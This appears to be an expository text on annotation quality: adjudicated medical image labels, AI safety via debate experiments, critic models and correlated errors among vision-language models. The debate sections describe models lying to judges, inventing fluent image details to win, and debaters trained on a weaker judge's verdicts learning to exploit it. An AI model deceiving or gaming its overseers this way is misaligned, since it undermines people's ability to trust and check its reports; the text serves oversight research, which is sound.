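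Even without blinding, a second reader can overrule the first, but both may still miss the same cancer. In Sossavi and colleagues' experiment where radiologists reviewed boxes drawn by a colleague or an AI system, the second reader missed a cancer in 45 cases, and the first reader had also missed it in 32 of them.

### Majority vote compared with discussion

*Grader variability and the importance of reference standards* (Krause, Gulshan and colleagues, 2017) compared two ways of settling disagreements between annotators, majority vote and adjudication. Three retina specialists independently graded 1,813 photographs for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease. Its earliest signs are microaneurysms, tiny bulges in the blood vessels that may be only a few pixels across in a photograph. The specialists then adjudicated by reviewing every image on which they had disagreed and discussing it until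 all three accepted one grade.

After discussion, the specialists graded 210 images as moderate disease or worse. Working alone, each had identified between 74% and 82% of these images, and their majority vote had identified 88.1%. The vote had missed the other 25, including 22 graded as having no disease.

The difference was larger for mild disease, where microaneurysms may be the only sign. After discussion, the specialists agreed that 125 images showed mild disease, but their majority vote had graded 58 of these (46%) as healthy. A vote tends to discard a correct minority opinion in such cases. Discussion also changed the grade of nine images from diseased to healthy.

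Three general ophthalmologists also graded the images in the study, and a retina specialist examined the 193 cases where their majority vote differed from the adjudicated grade. Missed microaneurysms accounted for 36% of these cases. Another 20% involved marks such as dust spots on the lens, which the ophthalmologists had usually mistaken for disease. Adding more graders to a majority vote does little to correct a mistake that most of them make.

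The choice of reference standard changed what the researchers could learn about their model. When they increased the resolution of its input images, its AUC for detecting mild or worse disease rose from 0.952 to 0.984 against the adjudicated grades, but by only about 0.01 against the majority vote. A developer who had only the majority labels might have decided that higher resolution was hardly worth the extra computation, because those labels omitted many of the details that higher resolution revealed.

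Adjudication is slow, but Krause and colleagues did not need it for most of their data. They trained the model on ordinary grades and used 3,737 adjudicated images, equal to 0.22% of the number of training images, to choose its settings.

In discussion, however, a confident specialist may persuade two others who were right, and the study had no independent test, such as another type of scan, to catch the error. The specialists also discussed only the images on which they had disagreed, so if all three overlooked the same microaneurysm and graded the eye as healthy, the reference standard recorded that grade as correct. Similarly, two people relabelled POPE, and any object that both missed stayed labelled as absent.

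### How pathologists look for missed dividing cells

A model's output can prompt annotators to discuss a detail that none of them has mentioned. Researchers who label tumour slides have developed a detailed protocol for this. Pathologists count dividing cells, or mitotic figures, to help judge how aggressive a tumour is. A slide may contain thousands of these cells or only a few, along with many others that look similar.

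Aubreville, Bertram and colleagues (2020), in *A completely annotated whole slide image dataset of canine breast cancer*, labelled 21 slides of tumours from dogs:

1. One pathologist searched every slide twice, marking dividing cells and look-alikes. Software presented the tissue as overlapping tiles, so that no area went unseen.
2. A second expert labelled each marked cell without seeing the first label. The two disagreed on 1,268 of 39,868 cells, about 3%.
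3. A detection model trained on 14 slides and searched the other 7 for cells missing from the list. The researchers repeated this until they had searched every slide with a model that had not trained on it.
4. The two experts independently labelled the new candidates, and a third settled their disagreements.

The third step matters because a model trained on a slide could have learned to treat that slide's overlooked cells as background. Training only on other slides reduces this risk, since a cell the pathologist missed by chance probably resembles others the pathologist marked.

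The search raised the count of dividing cells from 13,342 to 14,151, an increase of 809, or 6.06%. If the experts' labels are right, one pathologist who looked at every tile twice had missed at least 5.7% of the dividing cells in the enlarged set. The search also added about 9,600 look-alikes, so about one in thirteen added items was a dividing cell. This ratio is a poor measure of the model's skill because the researchers kept even its low-scoring candidates as look-alikes. A higher cut-off would have improved the ratio but might have missed some of the 809 cells.

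To find inconsistent judgements, the researchers then used another network to arrange all 50,286 cell images on one map, with similar cells near each other and a coloured box showing each label. The first pathologist reviewed the map and changed 1,392 labels, 621 to "dividing" and 771 to "not dividing". The second expert reviewed the changes, and a third settled the remaining disagreements. The final count was 13,907 dividing cells. The pathologist changed more labels on the map than had been added in the search for missed cells, which suggests that judging a cell consistently was at least as hard as noticing it.

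Annotators missed a larger share of the dividing cells on slides where such cells were scarce. On the ten slides with the fewest, the model's search raised the count by 10%, compared with 5% on the other 11. The pattern is much stronger in an earlier dataset of 32 slides, described in *A large-scale dataset for mitotic figure assessment on whole slide images* (Bertram, Aubreville and colleagues, 2019). On the 15 slides with the fewest dividing cells, review of model-selected cells raised the count by 49%, from 315 to 470, compared with 5% on the other 17.

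This fits the laboratory finding that people miss more targets when targets are rare, although the specialist here could take as long as needed. But some of the 155 additional cells may be errors. The slides with few targets also contained well over a thousand look-alikes, and if the experts wrongly accepted even 3% of them, that would account for dozens of the additions.

In both datasets, the second expert could see where the first had marked a cell, but not what the first had called it. Bertram and colleagues accepted the bias this might cause because they considered it a smaller risk than missing rare cells.

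### Why MIDOG++ kept so many false candidates

A reviewer who knows that nearly every candidate is real has little reason to look closely. *A comprehensive multi-domain dataset for mitotic figure detection* (Aubreville, Wilm and colleagues, 2023) describes MIDOG++, a dataset covering 503 tumours of seven types from people and dogs. The researchers set the model's detection threshold low, partly to avoid missing cells and partly to give reviewers many false candidates. They expected the false candidates to reduce confirmation bias, here the risk that an expert approves a cell because a person or model has already picked it out. Automation bias creates a similar risk.

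They also mixed the model's candidates with the cells the first pathologist had marked. The second pathologist received each cell as an image about 30 micrometres across, with only an identification number as its file name, so the name did not reveal the existing label. In the final dataset, 11,937 of the 26,288 cells are dividing and 14,351 are not, so an expert who labelled every cell as dividing would have been wrong more than half the time.

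Mixing the two sources may also have kept the experts from becoming reluctant to say "dividing". Radiologists become reluctant to report cancers when cancers are rare, and the experts might have done the same if they had seen only new candidates, of which one in thirteen was real. In the mixed set, nearly half of the cells were real. A project that labels photographs could likewise mix the model's new proposals with crops of empty glass and crops of people an annotator has already listed.

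The first two experts disagreed on 19.98% of the cells, and the rate ranged from 17% to 23% across tumour types and scanners. The third expert labelled 52.5% of the disputed cells as dividing, but this share ranged from 22% for soft tissue sarcoma to 70% for mast cell tumours. The third expert's vote decided the final label for about 5,250 cells, and a different third expert might have reversed many of those labels.

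The disagreement rate is much higher than the 3% for the dog breast tumours, but the experts were not necessarily less skilled, because agreement depends heavily on how many of the candidates are obvious. If a benchmark reports only an agreement rate, readers therefore can't tell much about how reliable its labels are for doubtful details.

More experts might not have helped much. Aubreville and colleagues cite earlier work by their group in which using more than three raters made the labels only slightly more stable. Another panel would probably reproduce stable labels, but the labels could still be wrong, since every panel may misjudge the same unusual cells.

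### Cells that the protocol cannot find

A dividing cell enters these datasets only if the first pathologist or the model proposes it and the experts then recognise it. The model learns what to propose from the first pathologist's marks, so it can find cells that the pathologist overlooked by chance. But if the pathologist regularly overlooks an early stage of division, the model learns to treat that stage as background, and the experts never see those cells.

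Proposing a cell for review doesn't help if the experts misjudge it. When two experts label a cell and a third decides only if they disagree, the result is the same as a majority vote of three. Suppose each expert independently recognises 10% of the cells of some unusual form. The first two will both reject 81% of them, which the third never sees. After the third settles the disagreements, only 2.8% of the cells are labelled correctly, compared with 10% for a single expert. The rest are labelled as look-alikes, so a model trained on the dataset learns not to report them.

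Pathologists could test some of these rejections with an antibody stain that marks dividing cells, much as the CAMELYON16 organisers used antibody staining to check for tumour deposits. The equivalent check for the woman behind the glass would be a sharper photograph taken at the same moment, or a record of who was in the shop.

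## Experiments with debate and with models as checkers

When nobody has a sharper photograph or a record of who was in the shop, a second model can still examine the image and dispute what the first one reported. One way to organise this is debate, in which two models argue for different answers to a question and a weaker judge, either a person or another model, decides which one wins. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed it as a training method in which each model is rewarded for winning. The method relies on lying being harder than refuting a lie. If that holds, honesty is the best strategy even when the judge could not have found the answer alone.

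### A judge who sees only a few pixels

Irving and colleagues tried the idea on MNIST, a collection of labelled handwritten digits. Their judge was a small neural network trained to recognise a digit from four or six of its non-black pixels, chosen at random. In the debate, two players saw the whole digit. One argued for the right digit, as given by MNIST's labels, and the other for a wrong one, and they took turns revealing a pixel to the judge. The judge then compared its scores for the two digits.

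| Pixels revealed | Judge's accuracy with random pixels | Honest player wins, liar may change digit | Honest player wins, liar names digit in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

The last column shows results from a demanding test. The researchers played a separate game for each of the nine possible lies and counted the image as a loss if any lie succeeded. The liar did much better when it could wait to see which wrong digit fit the pixels.

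A player can choose which pixels to reveal but can't alter them. In OpenAI's example, a liar tries to pass off a 5 as a 6 by revealing pixels along the 5's lower curve, but the judge still recognises the 5 once it has six pixels. Each revealed pixel is evidence about the digit, whatever the player's motive, and the opponent can't withdraw it. The liar has to find real pixels that fit the wrong digit better than the right one, while the honest player looks for pixels that only the right digit explains. An assertion is much easier to counter, because the opponent can assert the opposite and a judge who can't see the image has little basis for choosing between them.

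A debater's claim can be more trustworthy simply because the opponent could reveal a pixel to disprove it. In an informal version with people, the debaters argued about whether a hidden photograph showed a cat or a dog, and each could reveal one pixel. Suppose Alice claims a spot is green because it is the cat's eye. If the spot isn't green, her opponent Bob can reveal it and win, so if Bob doesn't reveal it, the judge can believe Alice about the colour. Irving and colleagues found it extremely difficult to lie in this game, but they reported no counts.

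Most of the successful lies in the digit game passed off another digit as an 8 or a 9. Irving and colleagues attribute this to the rule that players could reveal only non-black pixels, which meant an honest player could not point to the gap in a 5 where an 8 would have a stroke. In a debate about the shop window, a model that denies there is a woman behind the glass would likewise need to show the judge the empty glass as well as the objects around it.

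The players in the digit game were search programs, not trained models. They tried thousands of continuations before each move and could consult the judge while searching. The result therefore shows that honesty wins under near-perfect play with this judge, but it does not show that training would produce honest debaters.

### Sighted debaters and a judge who cannot look

In *Debating for Better Reasoning*, Adhikari and Lapata (2025) tested debate with a judge that read text instead of seeing the image. They used four open vision-language models of about 7 billion parameters each. The questions came from MME, a yes-or-no test of perception and reasoning, and from the multiple-choice parts of MMMU and MathVista, which cover college subjects and visual mathematics. Whenever two models gave different answers, each wrote a description of the image and argued for its own answer over two rounds.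 The judge, a larger language model that can't accept images, had only these descriptions and arguments. The tests' answer keys determined which answers were correct.

For comparison, a single model tried to persuade the same judge, which could ask it questions. The figures below cover only questions on which two models disagreed.

| Model | Accuracy alone | Judge with this model as sole adviser | Judge after debates involving this model |
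|---|---|---|---|
| Molmo-O | 30.7% | 46.5% | 59.3% |
| Molmo-D | 37.7% | 51.7% | 58.7% |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 45.2% | 55.3% | 58.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 55.0% | 59.9% | 60.5% |

Debate brought the judge's accuracy to about 59 or 60% whichever model took part, so the gain depends mostly on how accurate the model was beforehand. On average, the four models were right on 42% of these questions. Two models that disagree can't both be right, so one of them had the right answer about 84% of the time. If the judge was right only when one of the debaters was, it picked the correct one in roughly 70% of those cases.

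Much of Molmo-O's gain came from its partners. It was the least accurate of the four models on every test, so a judge that always accepted the other model's answer would also have beaten Molmo-O's own 30.7%. Always accepting Qwen2.5-VL's answer already gives 55.0%. A judge can improve on that only by recognising when the weaker partner is right, and it loses accuracy each time it wrongly overrules Qwen2.5-VL. When the two models differed greatly in accuracy, as Molmo-O and Qwen2.5-VL did on MME, debate made the results worse. Adding an opponent raised the judge's score by only 0.6 points over consulting Qwen2.5-VL alone, a difference that may be noise.

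A debater could win with a fluent invention because the judge was told to rate each argument for relevance, plausibility and detail, and to check it against the same debater's description of the image. Suppose one model invents a woman in a red coat arranging shoes behind the window, and the other reports only reflections. The invention is relevant, plausible, detailed and consistent with the first model's description, so it could get full marks. Models readily invent such details, as the tests with missing images showed. Adhikari and Lapata warn that an eloquent model can mislead the judge with an invented description, and they suggest giving future judges partial access to the image.

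Adding an opponent did protect the judge somewhat. When advising alone, all the models except Qwen2.5-VL persuaded the judge much more often than they were right. In debates, a model's share of wins was closer to its accuracy, although LLaVA-OneVision won less often on the tests where it was more accurate.

Adhikari and Lapata then used the judge's explanations as training data, without any human labels, and tested the trained models on benchmarks not used in training. Average accuracy rose from 45.3% to 52.1% for an older model, LLaVA-1.5, and from 63.2% to 67.5% for LLaVA-OneVision. Explanations from the sessions with only one adviser lowered LLaVA-1.5's average to 43.4% and raised LLaVA-OneVision's to 65.0%. The judge's verdicts were evidently useful, even though about 40% of them were wrong. But these gains are in short answers to test questions, so they don't show whether this training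 makes a model more or less likely to mention a faint detail.

### Critics whose objections the judge can check

A critic's objection may help a judge who can see the evidence decide where to look. Elasky and colleagues tested such judges on programming and logic problems that contained no images. One model proposed an answer, a second agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker model, which saw the whole problem and the proposed answer, judged whether the answer was correct. Test programs or hidden solutions established whether it actually was.

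The critic improved the judge's verdicts in three of five pairings of models, compared with letting the proposer defend its answer unopposed. In those three pairings, F1 averaged over correct and incorrect answers rose by 7 to 16 points. The share of wrong answers that the judge accepted fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, while the share of right answers it rejected hardly changed. In the earlier notation, s rose and m stayed about the same, so s − m increased.

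In the successful pairings, but not in the others, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's objections instead of just summarising them. In one unsuccessful pairing, the judge verified the answer for itself in 67 to 82% of its correct verdicts without a critic, but in only 16 to 31% with one. Elasky and colleagues regard the two conditions as a hypothesis because they had only five pairings. They also didn't train any model on the verdicts.

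An annotator who accepts a critic's word that the figure behind the glass is a mannequin would make the same mistake as those judges. The objection is useful if it leads the annotator to open a crop of the window and check, even if it turns out to be wrong. The critic needs to make only one objection, because later rounds of argument barely changed the verdicts in the successful pairings. A single critique would also cost an annotation project much less than a full debate.

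Experiments with model judges may understate how much debate would help human annotators, because people may use debates better than models do. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports this difference. It also describes earlier work that used a weaker model's verdicts on debates as the training reward. Accuracy on mathematical problems rose, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge. A judge of image descriptions who can't see the image would probably be easier to exploit, because a mathematical argument at least contains steps that the judge can check.

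### Agreement about the same part of the image

Models can also check one another without a separate judge, but their agreement is weak evidence that an answer is correct if they based it on different parts of the image. In *Seeing Before Agreeing*, Wang, Chang and colleagues (2026) asked three vision-language models 300 questions about photographs and had each model draw boxes around the evidence for its answer. All three models could see the image, and the test's answer key served as the ground truth.

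| Answers | Boxes | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| All the same | Matched | 92 of 107 (86%) |
| All the same | Did not match | 66 of 85 (78%) |
| Different | Did not match | 57 of 108 (53%) |

Unanimous answers were right more often when the boxes matched, though the eight-point difference could be due to chance in samples this small. Even when the three models agreed on both the answer and the place, they were wrong 14% of the time.

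The researchers built a method called EAGLE on this idea. Each model gives an answer, its boxes and a short statement of what the boxes show. If the answers, boxes and statements all match, the method accepts the answer. Otherwise, each model sees the others' evidence and looks again, and the method then favours an answer if the models that gave it drew their boxes in the same place. In one example, a model had mistaken a white chair for a backpack. After seeing the other two models' boxes, it changed its answer to grey, the backpack's real colour.

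Across six tests, EAGLE averaged 72.7%, compared with 69.6% for ordinary debate followed by a vote and 66.4% for the best method that used a single model. On four of the tests, removing the boxes and keeping only written descriptions lowered the average from 80.7% to 77.5%, which suggests that the boxes help beyond what discussion alone provides.

The results were less encouraging on V*, the test of small objects in large photographs. EAGLE scored 33.0% and ordinary debate 28.3%, but one of the three models, GLM-4.6V-Flash, scored 33.5% alone. A vote among models can evidently discard a correct minority answer about a small detail, as a vote among retina specialists did. All these scores were far below those of the commercial models with crops described earlier, so the comparison is weak evidence of how a committee of stronger models would do.

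Another option is to weight the models by reliability. *WISE* (Cherian, Doyle and colleagues, 2025) divides them into solvers, which propose answers, and reflectors, which check the answers and give feedback. It combines the results with a modified version of Dawid and Skene's method and reports accuracy 2 to 7% higher than with earlier forms of debate. Similar models in a committee are also likely to share errors, which mislead the original method.

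### Committees trained on annotators' marks

A committee of models can also mark hallucinated passages, as in the SHROOM-Visions competition, which treated the marks of three human annotators as the truth. *Vroom-Vroom at SHROOM-Visions* (Ehsan, Penttilä and colleagues, 2026) describes a committee of five models that could see each image. The committee came first in three of the four languages. The team trained four of the models on annotators' marks and gave worked examples to the fifth. The committee marked a passage as hallucinated if at least two models had marked it, which worked better than requiring three.

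The annotators agreed on little. Between 80 and 86% of the characters that counted as hallucinated, depending on the language, had been marked by only one of the three annotators. Some of the marked passages were true, such as correct place names that a model had inferred from the scenery. Annotators had marked these because they were hard to verify without a sign in the picture. A committee trained on such marks can improve its score by rejecting true statements that annotators would reject, much like the "human simulator" in the diamond example.

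On a labelled test set, Ehsan and colleagues compared how many of five models marked each character with how many of three annotators did. On average, 0.11 annotators marked a character that no model had marked, and 2.07 marked a character that all five had. The models' marks therefore agreed with the annotators' to some extent. But by the published counts, about 45% of the annotators' marks fell on text that none of the models had marked. Either the models missed hallucinations or the annotators rejected true statements, and the test set's labels can't show which, because they are the annotators' own marks.

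Ehsan and colleagues also warn that the committee may miss long, fluent hallucinations if fewer than two models flag them. Requiring only one model to flag a statement would catch more of them but would also reject more true statements, and on their test set it reduced agreement with the annotators in nearly every comparison.

### When models are wrong together

Debates and committees work best when the models make different mistakes. Models trained on similar photographs and captions may all have learned to associate shops with people, and so may all report a woman who isn't there. In *Hidden Clones*, Bugaud (2026) measured how strongly errors correlate across 17 vision-language models from eight families, including Qwen2.5-VL and Molmo, on three tests with short answers about images. A correlation of 0 would mean that one model's success on a question doesn't help predict another's, and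 1 would mean that the two always succeed and fail together.

| Test | Correlation within a family | Correlation between families | Independent voters that the 17 models amount to | Questions where the vote overrules a correct best model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VQAv2 (general questions) | 0.67 | 0.53 | 2.9 | 2.5% |
| TextVQA (text in photographs) | 0.59 | 0.46 | 3.6 | 1.5% |
| GQA (objects and their relations) | 0.73 | 0.58 | 2.5 | 6.5% |

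A standard formula shows why additional models help so little. If n models have an average correlation of ρ, they are worth about

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent votes. The five Qwen2.5-VL models, at a correlation of 0.67, are worth about 1.4. Choosing models from different families helps only somewhat, since the correlation between families is nearly as high. On VQAv2, a committee with one model from each family scored 86.6%, almost the same as all 17 models (86.7%) and the best single model (86.3%).

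Some of this correlation comes from causes other than shared inventions. Some questions are harder for every model, and errors in the answer key also raise the correlation, because all the models that read the image correctly are marked wrong on the same questions. These tests also require only short answers, so they don't measure how often two models would invent the same detail in a free description.

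Some errors that models share probably come from their language components. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models are both wrong, they tend to choose the same wrong option, especially if they are accurate or come from the same developer. The highest rate of such agreement it highlights, 97%, was between a Llama vision-language model and a related text-only Llama model. Two debaters built on related language models may make the same guess when the image is unclear.

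*The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (Zhang, 2026) offers more direct evidence that different models ignore the same images. Zhang blurred the part of each image that mattered most to the question and measured how much the probabilities of a model's possible answers changed. Across six models and three tests, the probabilities hardly changed for 40 to 97% of the questions. The questions least affected by blurring tended to be the same across models. The average rank correlation between models was 0.40, with 0.51 for models of the same family and 0.37 for models of different families.

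The output of each model's vision encoder usually contained information about the blur, but the language model did not use it. Simple classifiers reading that output could tell blurred images from clear ones 72 to 79% of the time, on a set of questions where blurring changed the model's top answer in only 2 to 11% of cases. In six published examples, three models all gave a wrong answer with more than 99% confidence, so neither a vote among them nor their stated confidence would have exposed the error.

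An answer that doesn't depend on the blurred region can still be right. Zhang found that on POPE, Qwen3-VL answered 10.5% of questions wrong in the fifth least affected by blurring and none wrong in the fifth most affected. On another test, MMVP, the pattern reversed, with errors on 15% of the least affected fifth and 25% of the most affected.

Shared errors are a particular problem for debates that begin only when two models disagree. The counts Adhikari and Lapata published for MME allow a rough estimate of how many errors are shared. On average, the four models were wrong on 25% of the questions, and two models disagreed on about 28%. Because the answers are yes or no, exactly one of two disagreeing models is wrong, so disagreements account for an error rate of about 14% per model. That leaves about 11% of questions on which both models gave the same wrong answer, compared with about 6%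 if their errors had been unrelated. More than 40% of the average model's errors therefore never reached the judge.

A developer could draw the judge's attention to some of these errors by assigning one model to argue against the shared answer, as in the digit game. That would help only if the assigned model could find evidence against that answer, which it couldn't do if it also mistook the mannequin behind the glass for a woman.
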